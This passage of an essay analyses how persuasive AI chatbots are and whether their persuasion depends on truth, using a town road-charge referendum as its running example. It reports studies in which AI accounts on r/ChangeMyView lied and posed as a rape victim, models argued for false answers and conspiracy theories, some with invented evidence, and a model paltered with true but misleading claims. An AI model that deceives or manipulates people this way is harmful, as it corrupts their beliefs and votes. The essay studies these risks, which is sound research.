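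The AI stayed ahead, but by only 1.5 points, and a number that small calls for some caution because the follow-up was not preregistered. Earlier experiments give a rough idea of the first few weeks. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. A campaign that wanted the resident's vote would therefore do best to reach her just before the referendum. Because the town votes only once, a 12-point shift can help bring in a road charge even if it fades by the following summer.

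### Earlier studies that found AI and humans level

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and twelve comparisons between AI and human persuaders. It reported the difference as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation describes how widely people's scores spread around the average). The result was 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09, so there was no reliable difference.

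The studies' results varied a good deal, and about 76 per cent of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel tried to explain these differences by the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. No factor made a significant difference on its own, but together they explained most of the variation, and the AI did much better in conversations than in single messages.

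That combined result is weak because it estimates five differences from only twelve comparisons. It also implies that the old GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, uses it to explain why newer studies of live conversation find an advantage for AI. He may be right about conversation, but these twelve comparisons provide little support.

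Simpler explanations could reconcile the parity result with the later experiments. The meta-analysis covers research available by May 2025, on models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and seven of its twelve comparisons used one fixed message. An AI limited to a single message of restricted length can't answer each of a reader's doubts at length within a second. If volume and speed gave the AI its lead, as the later experiments suggest, many of the earlier studies left out the conditions that produced it.

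Three of the seven studies used live conversation, and the AI won in at least one of them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders tried to talk people into quiz answers. Claude was more persuasive, but its advantage wore off over repeated interactions, while the humans' persuasiveness didn't fade. Repetition might therefore weaken the effect of an AI that talked to the resident every week, though nobody has yet tested that over months.

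In formal debates, an AI can match experts without surpassing them. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. It won 51.2 per cent of them and ranked sixth of the 21 participants. Raters scored it higher than the humans for clarity and confidence, but about the same for evidence and how convincing it was.

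### Little sign of it outside the laboratory

Tadepalli looked for an effect of AI on the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none, although AI this persuasive should be having some effect on real campaigns. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that but lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

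This is poor evidence about conversational AI. An advertisement can't answer a voter's question, and many things besides advertising make polls wrong. Tadepalli's examples of foreign influence operations have the same weakness. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a real audience to any extent, so they hardly tested whether the AI could persuade one.

Campaigns that texted voters with chatbots came closer to the laboratory conditions. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* on a West Virginia Democrat whose campaign sent 23,000 texts. About 400 people, or 1.7 per cent, had a conversation with the AI. Even if the AI had won over all of them, he would still have been far from winning a safe Republican seat.

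Vendors report more favourable numbers. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told KERA News that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts (*Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*, 2026). The firm also told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million messages and had over 35,000 conversations, or about one conversation for every 86 messages. Both sets of figures can be right, because some voters must have received several messages. Neither set measures how many people changed their minds.

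Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Cost estimates from Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, fit his argument. Including the cost of getting voters to engage, they estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with an AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful for a campaign but not revolutionary, and Chen and colleagues doubt that campaigns could easily find enough willing listeners.

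Tadepalli's more damaging point is that people who sign up to discuss politics with a stranger may hold their opinions loosely, so the experiments could exaggerate the AI's effect even on people who do listen. The finding that 48 per cent of opponents were persuaded does not refute this, since those opponents had also volunteered. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people who would avoid such conversations may respond differently.

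Linch describes an experiment outside the laboratory in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The accounts changed minds at a rate around the 98th percentile of users. They also lied freely, and one claimed to be a victim of rape. The experiment shows that an AI can persuade people who are not being paid to listen, but it provides little evidence of how persuasive an AI would be if it had to argue honestly.

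Most of the sceptics' evidence is about how rarely people have long conversations with a campaign's AI. This is relevant to how many people in the town would end up in the resident's position, and therefore to whether the AI could decide the referendum. It is much less reassuring about the resident herself, because she has already agreed to talk for fourteen minutes.

### What "superhuman" means today

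Linch sorts persuaders into four levels: the median human, the median professional, the human peak, and the superhuman. He places current AI between the median human and the median professional, which seems to contradict the experiments. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as persuasion, since Linch includes building relationships, seizing the public's attention and inventing new ideologies. He also gives more weight to his impression of real-world effects than to laboratory results.

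He also has in mind a much higher human standard, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy or Bill Clinton talking politics in person. Nobody has tested an AI against people like that. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than their debaters and canvassers. They also tested only strangers, and only in text. A friend the resident has trusted for twenty years might be more persuasive than the AI with one sentence.

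Current AI has beaten the best human persuaders tested against it, so it counts as a superhuman persuader in text conversations with willing strangers, as long as it can write at its own length and speed. The evidence is strongest for attitudes to public policy measured on the day of the conversation, and it does not show that AI is superhuman at persuasion in general.

People often use "superpersuasive" to describe a persuader who could convince almost anyone of almost anything. Clark (2026) reported the experiments under the heading "Superpersuasion" in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter about AI research, and Tadepalli quotes Elon Musk's prediction that many people will "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences". The AI in the experiments was far less persuasive than that. More than half of the listeners who initially opposed the policy still did not support it after talking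 to the AI.

Superhuman persuasion might not work mainly by argument either. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI that can influence a person's close allies and nearly all the information she sees, so she could not avoid it even if she tried. She would have no independent way to check what it told her. The resident is better placed because the AI reaches her through one chat window, and she can close it and ask a neighbour about the charge.

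## Testing whether the persuasion depends on truth

Suppose the resident leaves the chat convinced that the charge will cut traffic. She can't check the forecasts herself, so her main evidence is that the AI convinced her. That supports the claim only if the AI would have been less likely to convince her of something false.

Researchers can test whether persuasion depends on truth by having the same AI argue for many claims that the researchers know to be true or false, and counting how often it changes listeners' minds. The truth advantage is how much more often a persuader succeeds when arguing for a true claim than for a false one.

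### What being convinced is worth as evidence

If an AI argues for 100 claims, half of them true, and convinces listeners of 80 per cent of the true ones and 40 per cent of the false ones, it convinces them of 40 true claims and 20 false ones. A listener who knows only that the AI convinced her should put the chance that the claim is true at 40 in 60, or 67 per cent, up from 50. If the AI had convinced listeners of 80 per cent of both kinds, she would have had no reason to move from 50 per cent, however compelling she found the argument.

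Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, covers the general case:

odds after being convinced = odds before × (success rate for true claims ÷ success rate for false claims)

The odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50 per cent chance means odds of 1. The success rates affect the odds only through their ratio, so the same truth advantage in percentage points can change the odds a lot or very little. If an AI succeeds with 20 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, its success in persuading doubles the odds. If the rates are 95 and 85 per cent, its success raises the odds by only 12 per cent.

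The formula treats "I was convinced" as the listener's only new evidence. If she can tell good arguments from bad ones, the arguments themselves give her more evidence. The formula also assumes that the persuader would have argued for the same side whether or not that side was right. This is true of a Yes campaign's AI, but not of an AI that investigated impartially and then argued for whatever it found, because that AI's choice of side would be evidence.

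### Four experiments with an adviser of known reliability

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured success rates like these in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. In one, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and participants had to say when the jar was half full (day 9, not day 5). Participants in the first experiment got 49 per cent of the questions right, about the same as chance.

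Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments the adviser was an AI, GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. To give it a record, they had it argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted it as a success if the participant switched. Some participants received feedback, which meant seeing the correct answer after each conversation.

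| Experiment | Feedback | Average confidence before the last conversation | Success after four right answers | Success after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 21% | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 23% | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 95% | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 95% | 38% | 48% |

The third experiment gives the best evidence about feedback, because the researchers assigned it at random. It was also a severe test. The AI's last task was always to talk participants out of a correct answer, and the researchers chose the one that each participant held most confidently. With feedback, people followed an adviser that had always been right 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. (A further 217 participants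 in this experiment saw only a one-line hint with no argument, which was less persuasive.)

People without feedback could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded 81 per cent of those it disagreed with when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. But people who had resisted its false answers trusted it just as much in the last conversation. They seem to have been confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

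Even with feedback, distrust didn't fully protect participants. In the first experiment, those who had seen the AI get four answers wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 per cent of them took its advice on the last question. They also couldn't tell whether it had made honest mistakes or was following instructions to mislead them.

The resident gets no feedback before she votes. The town may wait a year or more to learn whether traffic fell, and by then fuel prices or a new bus route may also have affected traffic. So she can't learn from experience how much the AI's success depends on truth, and somebody else has to measure it for her.

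### How large the truth advantage is

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. They recruited adults online, asked some of them to act as advisers with the same instructions as the AI, and gave feedback to everyone else. The AI won agreement 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the human advisers.

The researchers then pooled conversations from all four experiments, using only those in which no one could tell from the adviser's record whether it was right this time. The AI succeeded in 81 per cent of conversations when it argued for the true answer and 71 per cent when it argued for the false one. Human advisers succeeded in 59 and 34 per cent, respectively.

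If the resident starts out giving the claim about traffic a 50 per cent chance of being true and the AI convinces her, then on the pooled figures her odds should rise by a factor of 81/71, or 1.14, which takes her to 53 per cent. If a human adviser convinces her, her odds should rise by a factor of 59/34, or 1.74, which takes her to 63 per cent. The AI is more likely to change her mind, but being convinced by it is weaker evidence that the claim is true.

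She would learn more if the AI failed to convince her than if it succeeded. It fails with 19 per cent of true claims and 29 per cent of false ones, so after a failure she should lower her confidence in the claim from 50 per cent to 40.

The comparison between AI and humans is shakier than those figures suggest. The AI's pool covers all four experiments, while the human pool comes only from the fourth. The listeners in the two pools also differed in how sure they were beforehand, at 65 per cent on average for the AI and 88 for the humans. The last conversations of Experiment 4 are a fairer comparison:

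| Conversations | Success, true answer | Success, false answer | Ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, pooled (Experiments 1–4) | 81% | 71% | 1.14 | 53% |
| Humans, pooled (Experiment 4) | 59% | 34% | 1.74 | 63% |
| AI, last conversation (Experiment 4) | 78% | 63% | 1.24 | 55% |
| Humans, last conversation (Experiment 4) | 65% | 33% | 1.97 | 66% |
| AI, first conversation (Experiments 1–4) | 82% | 60% | 1.37 | 58% |
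| Humans, first conversation (Experiment 4) | 51% | 43% | 1.19 | 54% |

In the like-for-like rows, humans still have a larger truth advantage than the AI, but the difference could easily be chance. In first conversations the AI has the larger advantage, although the human figures there rest on only 56 conversations. The experiments therefore don't settle whether AI has a smaller truth advantage than people do. They show more clearly that being convinced by the AI was weak evidence that a claim was true, since in none of the AI rows would it raise a 50 per cent chance of the claim being true above 58 per cent.

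The advantage of arguing for the truth also depended on how sure the listener initially was. Jones and colleagues estimate that among people who were 50 per cent confident in their answer, the AI would succeed 83 per cent of the time with the truth and 82 per cent with a falsehood. Among people who were 90 per cent confident, the estimates are 77 and 60 per cent. Confidence mostly protected people whose answer was right, because those who were confident and wrong were only slightly harder to persuade than the unsure. This protection is limited, since 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

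The resident is undecided, like the people for whom truth made almost no difference to persuasion. But these experiments used brain-teasers on which intuition was no better than chance, and she may know more about her own town's traffic than the participants knew about topics such as sourdough.

### Paid persuaders and paid listeners

The quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* paid participants for correct answers, which Jones and colleagues did not do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid humans tried to persuade some of the participants, arguing for the right answer about half the time, and a control group took the quiz alone.

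Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 89 per cent of the time when it was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85 and 35 per cent. These figures include everyone who would have chosen the answer anyway, so the gaps between them overstate the advantage of arguing for the truth. People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent right.

The change in accuracy is more informative. Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15 when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders changed it by 8 points in each direction. Averaged over both kinds of question, people who talked to Claude got about 69 per cent right, slightly fewer than people who talked to nobody.

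Those changes understate the advantage of truth, because only about 30 in every 100 answers would have been wrong without Claude, which left it fewer answers to correct than to overturn. If we assume that nobody moved away from the answer Claude argued for, it corrected roughly 41 per cent of the wrong answers and overturned 22 per cent of the right ones. By the formula above, if an answer had a 50 per cent chance of being right, being won over to it by Claude would raise that chance to about 66 per cent. The same estimate for human persuaders gives 70 per cent.

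These ratios are better than those from the brain-teasers, probably because the quiz takers knew more. A false argument is less persuasive to a listener who has some relevant knowledge.

Quiz takers also seemed to learn without help. Claude's success in persuading them of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success with right answers showed no clear decline. Quiz takers who had held to a correct answer against Claude's arguments were less likely to follow Claude afterwards. Jones and colleagues found no similar effect among people without feedback. Money may explain the difference, since people who lose money by trusting a bad adviser have more reason to keep track of how reliable it is.

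### Arguing people into and out of conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-checker classified about nine in ten of the theories as false, so the AI that argued against them was nearly always arguing for the truth.

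In the first study, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 12.1 points when it argued against them and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for them. The difference in size could be due to chance. GPT-4o with its safeguards in place had similar effects. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and said they had learned more from them than from the arguments against. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that listeners barely noticed inaccurate claims.

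The AI caused large changes of opinion more often when it argued for the truth. It moved 16 per cent of participants by 40 points or more when it argued against a conspiracy theory, and 7 per cent when it argued for one. That ratio of about 2.3 would raise a 50 per cent chance that the AI is arguing for the truth to 70 per cent, so a large swing in the resident's opinion may be better evidence than a small one. Costello and colleagues found this pattern after looking at the data, but it appeared again in their fourth study. It is also specific to conspiracy theories, where believing the truth nearly always meant rejecting something, so it may not hold for a claim about traffic.

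The third study comes closest to the resident's AI, which uses only arguments and evidence. The researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it took. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against the theories, but it now raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for them. The instruction gave the true side an advantage that it had not had before.

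Part of the drop occurred because the AI did not always do what the researchers asked. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote the theory, it had about 64 per cent of the effect of the same model without the instruction.

Even so, the AI kept raising belief in mostly false theories while the fact-checker rated only 5.9 per cent of its claims false. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues call this technique paltering, using true statements to create a false impression, as Daphne did when she convinced Charles that the closed shop was open.

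In the fourth study, each person talked to one of four leading models of the time, and the researchers explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 moved belief substantially in both directions. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and people who talked to it became less convinced of them even when the researchers had told it to argue for them. So the truth advantage depended heavily on how the developer had built the model.

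After a conversation that argued against a theory, the proportion of people willing to share a social media post supporting it fell by 24 points. Conversations that argued for a theory raised that proportion by less than 9 points with any of the models. The posts were imaginary, but the gap suggests that people apply a stricter standard to what they repeat than to what they believe. The resident has no such check on her vote, because she casts it in private.

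### A prosecutor who never lies

Paltering is possible even when the listener reasons well and the persuader leaves nothing out. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow described such a case. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants only to reach the right verdict, so he convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

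The prosecutor can't lie. He decides how to investigate, and *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) explains that the judge receives an honest report of the result. The judge also knows how the investigation works and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule.

If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and there is no investigation, the judge acquits all of them, because each is more likely to be innocent. If an investigation always finds the truth, he convicts the 30. If it always pointed to guilt, the prosecutor would win no convictions, because a judge who knew this would ignore the result, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) notes.

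The prosecutor does better with an investigation that is slightly blunt. Suppose it points to all 30 guilty defendants and also to 10 innocent ones. Three-quarters of those 40 people are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The prosecutor can go on adding innocent people until only half of the group is guilty. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) gives the best design, which points to every guilty defendant and to three-sevenths of the innocent ones:

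| | Guilty (30) | Innocent (70) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result points to guilt, judge convicts | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Result points to innocence, judge acquits | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants although, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) stresses, he knows that only 30 per cent are guilty. If the chance that a defendant is guilty is exactly 50 per cent, he could choose either verdict, but the prosecutor can break the tie by implicating one fewer innocent person. In every 100 cases, the judge reaches the right verdict in 70, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. He would also have been right in 70 if he had heard nothing and acquitted everyone. The honest investigation produces twice as many convictions as a perfect one would, without making him any more accurate.

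This prosecutor has a large truth advantage. He wins convictions against all of the guilty defendants and 43 per cent of the innocent ones, a ratio of 2.3, which is higher than any in the table from Jones and colleagues. But he raises the judge's belief in the defendant's guilt from 30 per cent to only 50 per cent, the minimum at which the judge convicts. A truth advantage improves people's decisions only if it moves them past the point at which they would act, and a clever persuader can stop exactly at that point.

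A Yes campaign could similarly commission an honest study that counts cars inside the charging zone but not on the streets around it. The study would show less traffic if the charge worked, and often also if the traffic had just moved to those streets. The AI could report the results in full and explain how the researchers had counted the cars. It would have told no lies and withheld no findings, so it would meet the process standard and probably the candour standard.

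The example depends on the prosecutor committing to a method in advance. An AI that follows the same instructions in every conversation comes close to doing that. But unlike the judge, who knows the method and can discount the result accordingly, the resident doesn't know the AI's instructions or why the campaign chose that study. She is therefore in a worse position than the judge, even if she reasons as well as he does.

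### Why truth should help, and when skill erodes it

We have good reason to expect a truth advantage, because false positions are harder to defend consistently. They conflict with other things the listener knows, and each question she asks may bring out a conflict. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to argue that the sourdough jar was half full on day 5, it conceded in 54 per cent of conversations. Across all the questions, it conceded in 8 per cent of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, and in one of the 1,467 in which it defended a true one.

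Discussion also seems to matter, because the bare hints in the third experiment were no more persuasive when they were true than when they were false. If truth helped only because true answers sound more plausible, it should have helped the hints too.

But some of this advantage reflects weaknesses that a better persuader may not have. With the concessions removed, the AI's pooled success rates were 81 and 73 per cent, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then dropped the questions that caused the most trouble. Human advisers did worst when they had to argue for a false answer they had themselves rejected, succeeding 26 per cent of the time. An AI may argue just as well for a claim it would deny if asked.

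The ceiling on success rates also favors false claims. A persuader who already succeeds with most true claims has little room to improve on them, so further skill mostly helps with false ones. In the last conversations of Experiment 4, GPT-5 beat the human advisers by 13 points when arguing for true answers and by 30 when arguing for false ones. Claude's lead over paid humans in the quiz was 3 points for right answers and 10 for wrong ones. An AI that convinced everyone of everything would have a ratio of exactly 1, and listeners could learn nothing about whether a claim was true from the fact that it had convinced them.

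Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. When a single AI argued for one answer and a judge questioned it, arguing for the true answer gave more skilled persuaders a smaller advantage.

Skill should increase the truth advantage when it is used to find and explain evidence that only the true side has. GPT-5 made false statements in about 5 per cent of conversations in which it argued for the truth, while human advisers did so in 35 per cent, sometimes inventing facts to support a correct answer. Greater knowledge helps the truth here, as long as the AI can't invent evidence it lacks and listeners can check what it tells them. An equally skilled opponent might help for the same reason. Skill at making weak evidence look strong reduces the truth advantage, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that methods that made AI more persuasive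 often made it less accurate.

Jones and colleagues point out that the true answer in these experiments was usually the one the AI would have given if asked. The AI's advantage when arguing for the truth may therefore partly come from arguing for its own opinion. If so, it would have the same advantage on questions where its opinion is wrong. The human results are mildly reassuring, because people who argued for the truth did just as well when they had originally got the question wrong, but nobody has shown the same for AI.

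### Running the test on the road-charging AI

To test its AI, a town would need claims like the ones the resident heard, but whose truth is already known. Researchers could take predictions that planners in other cities made before a charge began, hide the outcomes, and have the AI argue to undecided people that each prediction came true or that it didn't. They would have to choose the AI's side at random and give it the same instructions as in the real campaign.

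The town would need several hundred conversations for this test, because the 140 last conversations with GPT-5 in Experiment 4 were too few to confirm a gap of 15 points. The result would apply only to the AI's factual claims, such as its predictions about traffic and pollution.

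## Checking whether the listener can judge the argument

The resident can decide what to believe about road charging by judging the arguments or by judging whoever makes them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes both routes and calls the first extremely unpromising for a novice, because experts' training gives them such an advantage. The second leads to the novice-expert problem of deciding which expert to believe without being able to judge the expert's reasons. If she can do neither, she may recognise that the AI is giving her reasons and still have no way to tell good ones from bad.

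### Trusting someone whose reasons one can't assess

People believe many things without having evidence of their own. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) gives the example that he believed in relativity but lacked the mathematics to read the books that support it. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. By this argument, the resident doesn't need to know how to forecast traffic if she has good reasons to think the forecaster does.

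Hardwig argues that a layperson may raise objections to an expert's view, but only the expert can properly assess them, so the layperson may have to accept that an objection is bad even though it still seems good. He adds that someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse deference when an expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He adds that bias matters more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the arguments for themselves. An AI that works for the Yes campaign clearly falls under these exceptions. Without them, the advice to defer would be dangerous for the resident. She might object that drivers will move to the side streets, get a fluent reply about traffic models and conclude that she ought to defer.

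Hardwig saw little that a layperson could do when experts disagree, beyond suspending belief or choosing on some non-rational basis. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including formal credentials;
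- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman considered a novice choosing between two rival experts. The resident hears from only one, so she has to use the same evidence to decide how much to trust it.

### Winning the exchange as a sign of knowledge

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice can't verify. The resident can't check how many drivers would give up a journey to save £5, or judge how strongly that figure would support the charge if it were right. So her own assessment of the argument will rarely be enough to justify accepting its conclusion.

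Goldman suggests that the argument can help a novice indirectly. Suppose one expert rebuts every point a rival makes, and the rival never rebuts anything in return. A novice who can't assess the rebuttals can still take this pattern as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more. Goldman warns that he doesn't mean mere debating skill, and he thinks quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign because coaching can produce them.

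The novice here infers greater expertise from the performance, and a better chance of being right from greater expertise, but an AI can make both inferences unreliable.

A person's ability to answer objections is evidence of expertise because people usually have to study a subject before they can answer every objection to their view of it. If training has made an AI good at producing convincing replies on any subject, its replies don't show much about what it knows. GPT-5, for instance, never conceded when Jones and colleagues had it argue for false answers. Quick replies aren't evidence of expertise either, because an AI replies within a second whether or not its answer is sound.

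Even if the AI knows more about road charging than anyone in the town, a listener can't infer from its expertise that its conclusion is true, because the campaign chose the AI's side in advance. If the No campaign had hired it instead, the AI would have used its knowledge to argue against the charge.

Out-arguing the resident, who has no training in transport, is also weak evidence of the AI's expertise, because Goldman's sign depends on one expert defeating another.

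### Asking a second AI

The listener might paste the AI's argument into a different chatbot and ask whether it is right. Goldman shows why agreement between the two can be weaker evidence than it seems. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence that he is right. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

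Suppose a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and each of two AIs endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. One endorsement raises the chance to 80 per cent. If the AIs make their mistakes independently, a second endorsement raises it to 94 per cent, but if the second AI always copies the first, it stays at 80 per cent. If their mistakes partly overlap, so that the second AI endorses, say, 90 per cent of the true claims the first has endorsed and 60 per cent of the false ones, the chance rises to 86 per cent.

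AI systems share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used ten AI models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors, which made the ten worth about as much as 3.5 independent judges. A common formula gives the same result by dividing the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × r, where r is the average correlation. By that formula, when r is 0.21, a panel of any size is worth at most about 4.8 independent judges.

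*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a higher correlation of 0.39, at which nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Choosing better models doesn't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among those with the same developer or base architecture. Hossain and colleagues also found stronger dependence among the most accurate leading models, even when they came from different companies. None of this research was about road charging, so the figures may not carry over to the resident's questions. But it gives her good reason not to treat agreement among three chatbots as three independent confirmations.

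In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes Goldman's general principle that agreement between sources that aren't independent adds no evidence, and argues that the formal case for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is a careful adviser who copies only sources with good records, because her copying a source is some evidence about its record. But that wouldn't make agreement among AIs much more useful if they make the same errors because they learned from similar material.

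### Credentials, interests and track records

A degree in transport planning shows that qualified people found its holder competent. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts, so they have the same weaknesses. An AI's nearest equivalents are test scores and evaluations by outside bodies. These can show that the AI answers transport questions well when asked neutrally, but not how it behaves when a campaign has told it which answer to defend. The campaign can also change the AI's instructions or replace the model without the resident noticing.

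Interests are easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who couldn't follow the pharmacology could still have taken a study's sponsorship into account.

An AI has no personal finances or reputation to protect, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, mentions freedom from such pressures as part of the appeal of deferring to AI. But the people who build and pay for the AI do have interests, and its training and instructions can serve those interests. The most useful question the resident can ask the AI may be who set it up and what they asked it to do, provided she can confirm the answer outside the chat.

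Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Most people in 2000 couldn't have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see it if it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something the rest of us don't. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor chooses from thousands of medicines and picks the one that works.

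This kind of evidence works as well for an AI as for a person, because it doesn't depend on how the expert reasons or talks. But the record has to come from the same system doing the same job. A model's accurate traffic forecasts for a city's planners aren't a reason to trust it when it argues for a campaign. If nobody can check a forecast before the vote, the resident would need records from other towns.

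### Following an argument and finding its flaw

She may feel that she needs none of this, because she understood everything the AI wrote. Nguyen (2021) argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that people can feel something is clear without understanding it. Nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so people need a rough signal that they have thought enough. Nguyen hypothesizes that they often use the feeling of clarity as that signal, and take confusion as a sign to keep thinking. Anyone who can produce the feeling of clarity early enough can therefore get listeners to stop thinking before they discover what is wrong with the argument.

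When people understand something, scattered facts fit together and new cases become easy to explain. Nguyen points out that a false system can give people the same experience, and may do so more easily because its inventor doesn't have to get anything right. One flat-Earth believer told CNN that the universe now seemed more manageable.

Experiments support part of this, showing that people are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or in a more legible font. Nguyen's broader claim goes beyond those experiments, and he describes it as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. Nie (2024) goes further in *The dark side of clarity*, claiming that in certain cases the experience of something seeming clear may compel a person to believe it.

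Good teachers also explain things clearly, so clarity is no reason to distrust the AI. But following an argument, thinking she follows it, and being able to find its flaw can all feel the same to the resident.

Suppose the AI tells her that 4,000 cars enter the town centre each day, so a £5 charge will raise £20,000 a day for buses. It adds that the charge will cut traffic by a fifth. She can follow both points and repeat them to a neighbour. But if a fifth of the drivers stay away, the charge will raise only £16,000 a day. She has the information to notice this, but she could easily miss it because each step seems clear.

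There are some other flaws she couldn't find however carefully she read the argument. If the AI says that traffic fell in a city after a charge came in, traffic may have been falling everywhere, including in cities with no charge. To find that out, she would need figures that the AI hasn't given her.

Asking listeners whether an argument was clear therefore doesn't measure whether they can judge it. A better test would be to plant an error like the £20,000 in some conversations, count how many listeners point it out, and compare how far listeners change their views with and without the error. Researchers could also ask listeners what evidence would count against the claim, a question that somebody who had only memorised the argument would struggle to answer.

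### Claims that nobody can check later

How much the resident's weakness as a judge matters depends on whether anything will eventually expose a mistake. The AI's case for the charge contains claims of very different kinds:

| Claim | What could show that it is wrong | When |
|---|---|---|
| The charge will raise £20,000 a day if traffic stays the same | Arithmetic | During the chat |
| Traffic will fall by a fifth | Traffic counts, compared with similar towns | A year or more after the vote |
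| It is fair to make drivers pay | No test that both campaigns accept | Possibly never |

Nguyen makes the same distinction with bridges. If the theory behind a bridge is wrong, the bridge falls down, but a mistaken moral theory produces no such obvious failure. That makes morality a good field for a manipulator, because the victims never see a bad result that would lead them to distrust the feeling of clarity.

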